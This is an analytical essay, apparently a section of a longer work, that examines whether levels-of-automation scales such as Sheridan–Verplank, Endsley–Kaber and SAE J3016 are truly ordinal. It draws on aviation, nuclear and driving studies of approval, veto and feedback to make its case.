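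The levels are also defined as if the human can stop an action only before it starts. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a system for which this is false. When a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car, the computer immediately stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can overcome the resistance by turning harder. The computer starts sooner than it would at level 6, so the system is more automated in execution timing. But the driver can override it for as long as it acts, which may be longer than a two-second veto window. If so, the system is less automated in the human's opportunity to stop the action, which makes it incomparable with a level 6 system that has that window. Execution timing and the opportunity to stop the action are therefore separate dimensions, even though they change together between levels 6 and 7.

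### Approval and veto when time is short

*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found a strong preference for management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts. Their most common reason was control. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. In the same survey, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

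Inagaki also uses consent as the dividing line, with the human having final authority up to level 5 but not from level 6 upwards. Whether that authority gives people more control in practice depends partly on how often they manage to answer in time.

Suppose that the computer's proposed action is right with probability p, and that the human answers before the deadline with probability r. Suppose also that anyone who answers in time answers correctly. Things then go wrong only when the human is silent:

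- Approval (level 5) fails when the computer is right and the human does not answer: p(1 − r).
- Veto (level 6) fails when the computer is wrong and the human does not answer: (1 − p)(1 − r).

If the computer is right 90% of the time and the human's mean reaction time is again 10 seconds, then with five seconds to answer, approval fails in 55% of cases and veto in 6%. With 30 seconds, the figures are 4.5% and 0.5%. Approval is still the better rule if carrying out a wrong action is more than nine times as bad as missing a right one, which might be true of firing a weapon but usually not of braking a car.

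The human decides the outcome in the same share of cases, r, under both rules. Approval protects better against unwanted actions, but it also makes it more likely that a wanted action is lost because the human runs out of time. The outcome depends more on the default when the human has less time.

People who answer in time often don't answer correctly. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots had the authority to refuse but often failed to notice the problem, especially under time pressure, and so let the action go ahead. They were worst at noticing problems in how the automation carried out the instruction,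 and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots tend to check the displays where they expect to see a change and overlook changes elsewhere. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't check for it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who did open the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

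Requiring approval therefore doesn't reliably give people more control when time is short. The computer won't act without approval, but a pilot who approves a proposal without understanding it has no more influence over the action than at level 7.

Under management by exception, a long veto window is of limited use if the human can't tell when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods presented controllers, pilots and dispatchers with incidents from a future air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers found early intervention attractive, but it was hard to justify because it reduced the flow of traffic, and hard to carry out because of their workload. Late intervention was just as difficult.

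The best rule can also change during a single task. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the problem, decide whether to stop and begin braking. Above a certain speed, the aircraft can no longer stop safely on the runway. In Inagaki's mathematical analysis, the pilot should make the decision when the aircraft is well below that speed. If the aircraft has almost reached that speed and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should make it. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

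## Levels 7 to 10: what the human is told

At levels 7 to 10 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, as worded in 2000, the computer selects an action and carries it out without waiting for the human. These levels differ in what the computer tells the human.

Suppose the airliner's computer picks another airport and changes the route by itself when the destination closes.

| Level | What the computer does | What the pilots learn (2000 wording) |
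|---|---|---|
| 7 | Picks an airport and changes the route | A message announces every change |
| 8 | The same | They can call up a record of the change if they think to ask |
| 9 | The same | A message appears if the computer decides to send one |
| 10 | The same | Nothing |

The aircraft flies to the same airport in all four cases. (The 2000 wording of level 10 mentions only that the computer ignores the human. Reading this as "never reports" continues the pattern of the rows above it.)

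The eight-row list on PetroWiki goes straight from a computer that acts and informs the human to one that "does everything autonomously". It covers the same range of ways to divide the work without rows for reports on request or at the computer's discretion.

### Deciding whether to act at all

In the 1978 wording, the step from level 9 to level 10 changes who decides whether to do the job but leaves the reporting the same. A level 9 computer would divert the airliner when the pilots told it to, while a level 10 computer would decide for itself that the flight needed diverting. The human gives up another decision, so level 10 is more automated in the ordinary sense.

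This kind of initiative can vary independently of what the human is told. No row describes a car that decides by itself to brake, as at the 1978 level 10, but always displays a message afterwards, as at level 7.

Later summaries can lose the distinction. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a workshop presentation, credits its list to Sheridan and Verplank. But at its level 10, the computer decides whether the human should receive any information and, if so, what. In that version, levels 7 to 10 differ only in reporting, although the same slide describes the list as a progression from no automation to full automation.

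### Feedback at every level

Feedback is the information people get about what the automation is doing and what effect it has. It defines the levels only at the top of the scale, but designers have to decide at every level how much to provide. A level 4 system that recommends an airport can show or hide the ones it rejected. A fully automatic system can display every step it takes.

Researchers have varied automation transparency, meaning how much of a system's workings its users can see, across this whole range. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* systematically reviewed 17 studies, in six of which people responded to proposals from the automation. In one of these six, participants acting as air traffic controllers accepted or rejected the computer's advice on keeping aircraft apart. The human had the final decision, so the system was well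 below level 7. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested transparency in a more autonomous system, which avoids collisions and groundings on its own. They asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from it.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied operators who controlled uninhabited vehicles with a decision aid and could choose how much transparency information they received. This resembles the "only if asked" rule of level 8, but here the aid supports a human decision, and the scale has no level that combines the two.

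Feedback can be rich or poor whoever makes the decision, so it is a separate dimension. The Sheridan–Verplank scale mixes it with the division of work, and at least one other scale does too. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey on the fairness of automating judicial decisions, uses a separate scale for gathering information. At both the "high" and "full" levels of that scale, the computer gathers, filters and prioritises the information, but at the "full" level it displays none of it.

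### Reporting as a decision

A good reply to this argument is that deciding whether to tell the human is itself a decision, and at level 9 the computer makes it. At level 7 the designers have already made it by requiring a report every time. A level 9 computer therefore makes one more decision than a level 7 computer, and is more automated in the same sense that applies lower down the scale.

The reply works for levels 7 and 9 but not for level 8, where the human has to ask.

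| Level | Who decides, each time, whether the human is told | Who has to act for the human to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Nobody: the rule is always to report | The computer |
| 8 | The human | The human, by asking |
| 9 | The computer | The computer |
| 10 (2000 wording) | Nobody: the rule is never to report | The human gets no report |
| 10 (1978 wording) | The computer | The computer |

Moving from level 7 to level 8 gives the human an extra decision and an extra task. If levels are ranked by the share of decisions handed to the computer, level 8 should come below level 7. The 2000 wording of level 10 has a similar problem. A computer that never reports has no decision to make about reporting, so it has less discretion than a level 9 computer. The 1978 wording of level 10 avoids this problem because the computer still decides whether to report.

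One could instead rank the levels by how little the human learns. That puts level 8 above level 7, but the order of levels 8 and 9 depends on the people and the machine. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day and ten of them are wrong. An operator at level 8 who asks about 50 actions at random will hear about a wrong one every two days on average. A level 9 computer that reports the 30 most unusual actions might include eight of the ten errors every day. But if a faulty sensor gives the computer bad data, it may find nothing unusual to report, and the level 8 operator who asks at random will learn more.

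### Norman's two co-pilots

A computer that judges well what to mention is close to what the cognitive scientist Donald Norman wanted. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that the real problem was poor feedback. Critics in the 1980s had instead blamed accidents on "overautomation", which left people watching machines they no longer controlled.

In one of his cases, from 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could do no more. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak that was making one wing lighter. The crew found out because the second officer noticed the fuel level falling in tank 3, although all the engines were supposed to be drawing from tank 2. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds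 out of balance.

Norman asked readers to imagine the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain gives up the same work either way, but the feedback differs. A first officer who had to correct the aircraft more and more would probably say so, and the crew would start looking for the cause.

The imagined first officer also behaves like a level 9 computer, mentioning only what seems odd. Norman did not want automation to report everything. He thought alarms were already overused, and compared systems that report too much to a nagging back-seat driver. Choosing what to mention takes judgement that the autopilots of the time lacked, so he concluded that automation was not yet powerful enough. His remedy for poor feedback could therefore mean a higher level of automation.

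A third case, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The first officer remarked that the approach was too low, and the captain did not respond. The captain rarely answered such calls, so the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated, possibly dead. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Poor feedback can therefore do harm without automation. These cases also suggest that Norman's talkative first officer is an optimistic standard, since human colleagues can fall silent too.

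The fuel leak supports his argument less than he allowed. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll, which confirmed the imbalance. A pilot flying by hand would have felt that tendency earlier. Better design might have replaced that cue, but the crew lost it because the autopilot was flying.

The autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel in front of the pilots, so the problem was partly visible. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a Boeing 727 simulator, and the second officer did not notice the wheel's position despite having read the accident report. Information that people have to look for has the same weakness as a report on request, because they need a reason to look.

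### How automation changes feedback

In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt explain why automation and poor feedback so often go together. Automation may remove a cue. A driver normally stays in lane partly by feeling the forces on the steering wheel, and automatic lane keeping may take that feeling away while leaving the view of the road. Automation may also replace one kind of feedback with another. When paper mills moved operators from the factory floor to control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells they had relied on and had to learn to run the plant from instruments.

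Automation may also process the raw data into a simpler picture. The cruise ship Royal Majesty had an electronic chart that combined data from several navigation sources. When the ship lost its satellite signal, the system began estimating the position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the chart showed the ship on course while it drifted many miles away. The crew missed lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, and discovered the error only when the ship ran aground.

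The chart gave the crew a position throughout the voyage but no indication of how accurate that position was. The scale distinguishes between systems that always, sometimes and never report, but a system that always reports can still leave people badly informed.

Lee and Seppelt add that people who monitor automation for long periods may gradually lose the skills and expectations they need to spot a failure. Feedback and the division of work are separate dimensions, but they tend to change together in practice because automating more of a task usually reduces feedback unless the designer deliberately restores it.

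### When silence is the design

Some designers want automation to be silent. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that engineers use "transparency" for two opposite things. It can mean that people see into the automation, or that the automation is so unobtrusive that people see through it to the task. Skraaning and his colleagues prefer "apparency" for the first meaning, a word they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report.

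Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. It activated without any notice to the pilots, and the flight manual did not mention it. In two crashes that killed 346 people, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots tried to counteract a system they did not understand.

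Electronic stability control in cars works just as silently. It corrects a loss of grip during braking and steering without consulting the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that automation should never perform or fail silently, which PetroWiki repeats from Charles Billings, a specialist in aviation automation. Judged by what they report to the human, both systems belong at level 10 in the 2000 wording.

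MCAS also had problems besides its silence. Skraaning and colleagues wonder whether a silent version might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree. Boeing had considered a warning light, but it would have come on when MCAS failed, not whenever it acted. The levels cover only reports of what the computer did, so they don't distinguish announcing an action from announcing a fault.

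### Experiments on transparency

An experiment can isolate the effect of feedback by keeping the automation's job the same and changing how much of its work people see. Accidents differ in too many other ways to allow this.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, did this in three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. In the first two, they made visible the workings of controllers, protections, interlocks that block unsafe combinations of actions, and other automation that controls individual parts of the plant. The crews performed better in both. In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures and had its own displays, and the improvement did not reappear.

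The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so the failure could be due to either. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that behaves like an agent. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

Evidence from military research is mixed. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model in which a system reveals its goals, then also its reasoning, and then also the outcomes it expects. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments that tested the model:

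| Measure | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, sometimes did not |
| Workload | Mostly weak, or limited to some components of workload |
| Trust | Clear in some results, confined to parts of the data in others |
| Situation awareness | Small improvements in one study, none in another |

They found the results too inconsistent to validate the model, partly because designers had interpreted it differently and sometimes put the same information at different tiers. They also recommended adding a control condition.

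Transparency therefore has no consistent effect, but the first two nuclear experiments give good reason to think that it can change performance even when the division of work stays the same. This affects how to interpret any result from the top of the scale. Suppose operators at level 10 take longer to notice a failure than operators at level 7. In the 2000 wording, the computer selects and executes at both levels, so the delay may come entirely from the missing reports. An engineer who attributed the delay to the extra automation might give some of the work back to the operators, when it would be simpler to switch the messages back on.

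## Testing the order by comparing levels on every dimension

The ten levels differ in who generates the options, who selects one, what starts the action and what the computer reports afterwards. If we code each dimension numerically, every level becomes a profile of four numbers, and we can check whether each level dominates the one before it.

### Coding the ten levels

A higher code means that the computer does more or tells the human less.

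| Code | Generation | Selection | Start | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human generates the options | The human selects from the full set | The human carries out the action | The computer always reports |
| 1 | The computer generates them | The computer narrows the set | The computer acts on approval | It reports on request |
| 2 | – | The computer proposes one option | The computer acts unless vetoed | It reports at its own discretion |
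| 3 | – | The computer decides | The computer acts at once | It never reports |

In the 2000 wording, the levels have these profiles:

| Level | Generation | Selection | Start | Silence | Change from the level before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The computer generates the options |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | It narrows them down |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | It proposes one |
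| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | It acts on approval |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | It acts unless vetoed |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | It decides and acts at once |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | It reports only on request |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | It reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | It never reports |

From each row to the next, no code decreases and at least one increases, so each level dominates the one before it. Because dominance is transitive, these nine comparisons establish the order of all 45 pairs. The ten levels therefore form an ordinal scale on these four dimensions.

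This result uses only the order of the codes within each column, so it needs no weights but also gives no distances between levels. The codes in each row add up to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the almost even spacing of these totals comes from the coding. Adding a separate code for a shortlist of two, between a longer shortlist and a single proposal, would widen the gap between the totals for levels 3 and 4 without changing any system.

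The zeros for silence at levels 1 to 6 are partly an assumption, because the 2000 wording contains nothing about a report after the action at those levels. At levels 1 to 4 the human carries out the action and so knows about it without a report, but at levels 5 and 6 a designer could leave the report out. Johnson and colleagues drew a hybrid that allows a veto but reports only on request. Its profile, (1, 2, 2, 1), is incomparable with level 7's, (1, 3, 3, 0), because it is lower on the second and third dimensions but higher on silence.

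### Adding and removing dimensions

Without the silence column, levels 7 to 10 tie because they all have the profile (1, 3, 3). The order still holds, but with seven ranks instead of ten. Anyone who thinks reporting is unrelated to the amount of automation should therefore treat levels 7 to 10 as one level.

Adding a column can separate levels with the same profile. Inagaki's level 6.5, where the computer announces an action as it begins, has the same profile as level 7 because the silence column shows whether the computer reports an action but not when. A column for the timing of the report would put level 6.5 between levels 6 and 7.

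An extra column can also destroy the order. If showing the human all the options counts as work done by the computer, the computer does more of that work at level 2 than at level 4, and the two levels become incomparable. Adding columns can never make incomparable systems comparable, because each stays ahead on the dimension where it was already ahead. A critic therefore needs only one more relevant dimension on which a higher level is less automated than a lower one.

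The result also depends on how each column is scored. If the last column recorded who decides whether to report, instead of how readily the computer reports, level 8 would no longer dominate level 7.

The 1978 wording requires two more columns. The first is initiative, or who decides whether the job should be done at all. Adding this column makes level 10 dominate level 9, which it would otherwise tie, because the two levels differ only in initiative.

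The second is implementation, or who does the physical work. At level 1 the computer implements the job, whereas at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not carry out. If carrying it out means doing the physical work, level 4 is ahead of level 1 on generation and selection but behind on implementation, so the two would be incomparable. Levels 2 and 3 would also be incomparable with level 1 if the human does the physical work there, so the order would already fail between levels 1 and 2.

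On another reading, the human at level 4 gives the command and the computer moves the arm, as it does at level 1. The implementation column is then the same at every level, and the order holds. This reading fits the original setting better, since Sheridan and Verplank wrote about remotely operated machines, and their table had an entry for starting an action but none for performing it. The problem returns if someone applies the 1978 wording to work that people do by hand at some levels and leave to a machine at others.

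### One path through 128 combinations

The four columns allow 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 profiles, of which the list uses ten. Not all the others are workable. Three rules exclude the contradictory ones:

- If the human carries out the action, the computer has no action of its own to report, so the silence codes 1 to 3 don't apply. This removes 24 profiles.
- If the computer acts at once, it must also have decided what to do. This removes another 24. (When a machine acts as soon as a human picks an option, the choice serves as approval, so the start code is 1.)
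- If the computer has the final decision, it doesn't wait for approval or allow a veto. This removes 16.

That leaves 64. The rules are debatable but fairly permissive. For example, they allow a dispatch program that decides where drivers must go and leaves the driving to them.

Each of the 54 workable profiles outside the list is incomparable with at least one of the ten levels. To be comparable with all ten, a profile would have to fit between two neighbouring levels. Most neighbours differ by one point in one column, so no profile can fall between them. Levels 6 and 7 differ by one point in each of two columns, but the two profiles between them, (1, 3, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 0), are both contradictory.

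Here are two ways to use a computer on a car journey:

| System | Generation | Selection | Start | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person picks a route from a full list, and the machine drives it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An adviser program names one route, and the person drives | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one machine does the driving but none of the route selection, and another does most of the route selection but none of the driving. Neither ranks above the other, because each is more automated on one dimension. Many people would call the first more automated because driving takes more effort than choosing a route, but that ranking depends on how much weight each task gets. A surgeon might give more weight to selection, because deciding whether to operate can matter more than who holds the instrument.

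The adviser is an ordinary level 4 system, but the machine that drives has no level. It dominates level 2, level 5 dominates it, and it is incomparable with levels 3 and 4.

The 64 workable profiles form 2,016 pairs of possible designs, and 1,108 of these pairs (55%) are incomparable. Incomparable pairs will be less common among actual products if engineers mostly build systems close to the ten levels.

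### The same test on Endsley and Kaber's levels

Mica Endsley and David Kaber drew up their own ten levels for work such as manufacturing, air traffic control, piloting and teleoperation. Their paper *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents the scale and an experiment on it. The scale divides a task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each of these four functions to the human, the computer or both.

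Kaber and Endsley (1997) published the full set of assignments in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Below, 0 stands for the human, 2 for the computer and 1 for both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Action support | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Batch processing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
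| 4. Shared control | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Decision support | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6. Blended decision making | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7. Rigid system | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8. Automated decision making | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9. Supervisory control | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10. Full automation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This list fails the test. Of the 45 pairs, 42 are in order, but three are incomparable:

| Pair | The lower-numbered level is more automated in | The higher-numbered level is more automated in |
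|---|---|---|
| Batch processing (3) and shared control (4) | Implementing | Generating |
| Blended decision making (6) and rigid system (7) | Selecting | Generating |
| Rigid system (7) and automated decision making (8) | Generating | Selecting |

If an airliner has to divert under a rigid system, the computer alone draws up the list of airports, the pilots pick one, and the computer flies there. Under automated decision making, the pilots can add airports to the list, but the computer picks one. The pilots lose control over the list in the first system and over the choice in the second.

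Six orders of these ten levels are consistent with dominance, including the published numbering. Batch processing and shared control can swap places, and the rigid system can go below blended decision making, above automated decision making or between the two.

Some sets of weights produce the published order. Suppose each point is worth g for generating, s for selecting and i for implementing. The rigid system then scores above blended decision making if 2g > g + s, which means g > s. It scores below automated decision making if 2g < g + 2s, which means g < 2s. Shared control scores above batch processing if g > i. The published order therefore holds if generating is worth more than selecting or implementing, but less than twice as much as selecting. The assignments themselves give no reason to choose such weights.

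If "both" counts the same as "computer", every pair of levels can be compared. A defender of the numbering could argue for counting it this way instead of as halfway, because a computer that generates options alongside a human may generate just as many as one that works alone. But levels 2 and 3 then tie, as do levels 4, 5 and 7, and levels 6, 8, 9 and 10. The rigid system (level 7) also ranks below blended decision making (level 6), the reverse of the published order.

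Researchers can still compare particular levels. The rigid system and supervisory control differ only in who selects, so when Kaber and Endsley found no significant difference in performance between them, the finding was about selection and did not require ranking the other eight levels. The problem arises when someone uses all ten numbers as a single variable.

### Critics of the order

Johnson and colleagues used the heading "Levels Are Neither Ordinal nor Representative of Value". They doubted that selecting an option always ranks above fetching the options, or that starting an action always ranks above reporting it.

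A computer that fetches and filters options for a human to choose from has the profile (1, 1, 0, 0). One that picks the best of the options a human has fetched has the profile (0, 2, 0, 0). The two are incomparable, so Johnson and colleagues are right that fetching and selecting have no fixed rank. But the Sheridan–Verplank scale doesn't have to rank them, because the computer takes over generating options at level 2 and keeps doing it at every higher level. The same goes for starting and reporting, provided that levels 5 and 6 include a report. Johnson and colleagues' argument therefore works against a ranking of functions, or of all possible systems, but not against the order of the ten levels in the 2000 wording.

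Two years later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, made the milder claim that levels "aren't consistently ordinal". Part of their reason was that autonomy has two senses: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers controlled them closely because a failure would have been so costly. Another machine might mistakenly be left to run freely in a situation it can't handle. The rovers are more self-sufficient but less self-directed than that machine, so neither is more autonomous overall.

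This is a good objection to ranking machines by autonomy. It affects the ten levels less, because they describe what a computer may do without human approval, not how well it does it. A route planner at level 7 stays at that level even if it plans bad routes.

Bradshaw and colleagues also quoted a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force's members unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems of using autonomy, and recommended that the department abandon the debate over them. They thought people had misread Sheridan's list as steps of increasing difficulty and had tried to turn it into a plan for developing new systems. Dominance does not support such a plan. A level 6 computer needs a message display and a cancel button that a level 10 computer does not, so an engineer might well find level 10 easier to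 build.

The task force also objected to giving a whole vehicle one level, because a mission involves many functions that run at the same time and divide the work differently. Even if the levels are perfectly ordered, they may not rank one vehicle above another. For example, if one drone navigates at level 7 and aims its camera at level 4, and another has these levels reversed, the first ranks higher on navigation and the second on camera aiming, so neither ranks higher overall.

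### Airlines that gave up their levels

PARC (2013), a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), submitted the work of a joint working group on flight-deck automation, which had analysed safety and operational data. The group found that several airlines had begun with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After training and flying with these definitions, several airlines concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", as quoted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018).

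The reason was that pilots switch the features on and off independently. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot what attitude to fly, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the flight management system works out the path. If each is either on or off, there are 16 combinations, although pilots may not use them all. Of the 120 pairs of combinations, 55 are incomparable. For example, steering by hand with the autothrottle on can't be ranked against setting the power by hand with the autopilot on.

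A hierarchy could include at most five of the 16 combinations, starting with all four features off and turning on one at a time until all four are on. It would leave out the other 11, even if one of them suited the situation best. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose an appropriate combination without assigning it a level.

These were the airlines' own lists, not the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and the experience of several airlines isn't a controlled comparison. But their explanation describes incomparability exactly. They reached it by using levels and had no theory of measurement to defend.

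Jamieson and Skraaning report similar difficulty in process plants, where controllers, protections, scripts and programs work together and assigning the whole system to an ordinal level becomes speculative. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented both the Sheridan–Verplank and Endsley–Kaber lists and asked whether anyone there was finding the idea useful, and nobody said yes. This is evidence about usefulness, and a list can be correctly ordered without being useful to drilling engineers.

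Vague boundaries between levels cause a different problem, because a system that fits several levels has no single rank. In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), who works at the FAA, examined three categories that the agency had proposed for future urban aircraft. In the first, the human is always in direct control. In the second, the human supervises and can take full control at any time. In the third, the automation tells the human when to act. The categories run in a plausible order from more human control to less, but Kaliardos pointed out that current airliners seem to fit all three, because pilots supervise the automation, take direct control when they need to, and receive alerts.

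### What Sheridan and the car engineers intended

According to *Unsafe At Any Level* in Communications of the ACM, Sheridan explained in 2018 that he had never meant levels of automation as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the levels for self-driving cars as a key example of levels that don't suit their context.

This limits the list's use without withdrawing the claim that its levels are ordered. A designer can accept that level 7 is more automated than level 6 and still not know which to build.

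The driving levels come from standard J3016, published by the engineering body SAE International, and run from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has section headings that read "Level or Category" and aims to be descriptive rather than normative. SAE International's *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) calls J3016 a nomenclature standard. The terms "category" and "nomenclature" suggest a nominal scale, but SAE International's summary of the 2014 edition describes "a step-wise progression through the levels", which suggests an ordinal one.

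Whatever the name, the levels can take the same test:

| Level | Speed and steering | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system can't continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | – |
| 1 | System does one of the two | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System does both | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human | Limited conditions |
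| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

Each level dominates the one before, so the six levels are in order. Systems at the same level may still be incomparable. Kaliardos notes that Level 1 covers control of either speed or steering. A car that only keeps its speed and a car that only steers are both Level 1, but each automates something the other leaves to the driver.

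Systems at different levels can be incomparable too. "Limited conditions" might mean one campus or every motorway in a country. A Level 4 shuttle that runs on one campus needs no driver there, but a Level 2 car automates some of the driving on far more roads. If the range of conditions counts as a dimension, a higher level doesn't guarantee more automation.

SAE International's J3016 standard avoids some hard cases by excluding automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, on the grounds that they intervene only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. Stability control corrects a skid without waiting for the driver, which puts it at level 7 or higher on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, but under J3016 it isn't driving automation at all. Both classifications make sense, because the Sheridan–Verplank scale concerns a single decision and J3016 concerns sustained driving,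 but nobody could convert one scale's levels into the other's.

In a passage quoted in Communications of the ACM, the standard states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. So if a driver stops watching the road in a Level 2 car, it does not become a Level 3 car.

### An ordered list that leaves systems out

A defender of the Sheridan–Verplank scale can accept that all these pairs are incomparable and still hold that the scale is ordered, because the pairs are not on its list and an ordered list need not cover every case. The Mohs hardness scale has ten reference minerals, and nobody rejects it for omitting thousands of others.

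That reply is enough to defend the order of the ten levels. If an experimenter builds three systems that match levels 2, 5 and 7 on all four dimensions, the level of those systems is an ordinal variable. Other designs don't change that, just as the order of three people by height doesn't depend on how tall anyone else is.

The comparison with minerals also shows the limit of the reply. A geologist can place a new mineral by scratching it against the reference minerals. A mineral that scratches number 5 and is scratched by number 6 belongs between them. With automation, the equivalent test is often inconclusive. The machine that drives a route chosen by its passenger is above level 2 and below level 5, but no further comparison can establish whether it is above or below level 4.

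A researcher could still record the machine as "between 2 and 5" and safely rank it against anything at level 1, 2, or 5 and above. For other systems, the bounds are useless. Suppose a passenger enters their own route and the machine drives it without ever reporting. The system's profile is (0, 0, 1, 3). It dominates only level 1 because the machine generates nothing, and only level 10 dominates it because the machine never reports.

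To rank such a system more precisely, a researcher has to add a rule about which dimensions matter more. For example, when Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014, they used three postulates to rank systems that differed in both the level and the stage of automation.

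## Level as the variable in an experiment

An experimenter who builds only comparable systems has an ordered set of conditions, but many common analyses need more than an order.

### What each analysis takes from the numbers

Suppose three groups of equal size work at three levels of automation, and their mean scores are 10, 16 and 12.

An analysis of variance treats the levels as separate conditions and tests whether their mean scores differ by more than chance would produce. A trend test checks whether scores tend to rise or fall from lower levels to higher ones. A regression fits a straight line and gives its slope, the change in score per level. A linear contrast does much the same by multiplying the means by evenly spaced weights (−1, 0 and 1 for three levels) and adding the results.

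| Analysis | Scale it needs | Changes to the level numbers that leave the test result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conditions | Nominal | Any renumbering |
| Trend test | Ordinal | Any that keeps the order |
| Slope or linear contrast | Interval | Only x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 |

If the experimenter codes the levels 1, 2 and 3, the slope is +1.0, so each level seems to add a point to the score. If the experimenter codes them 0, 1 and 10, the slope is about −0.05, so automation seems to do slight harm. The scores are the same in both cases, and both codings keep the levels in order.

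Call the distance from the lowest level to the middle one a, and the distance from the middle one to the highest b. The slope then has the same sign as

8a − 2b.

The slope is positive if the second step is less than four times as large as the first, and negative if it is more. An ordinal scale doesn't specify the ratio of the two steps, so it can't determine the slope's sign.

The slope has the same sign under every spacing of the levels if the means rise at each step or fall at each step. For means of 10, 12 and 16, the slope is +3.0 with the first coding and +0.54 with the second. The experimenter can report that scores rose with the level, but not by how much per level.

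A steady rise guarantees a positive slope for every spacing, but it is not necessary. With equal groups, it is enough that wherever one cuts the list in two, the levels above the cut have a higher average than those below. The example fails this test at the cut just below the top level, because the top level has 12 and the levels below it average 13.

### Ten conditions and thirty students

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels of their scale, which assigns monitoring, generating, selecting and implementing to the human, the computer or both. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports the experiment, and Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper appears to describe the same one.

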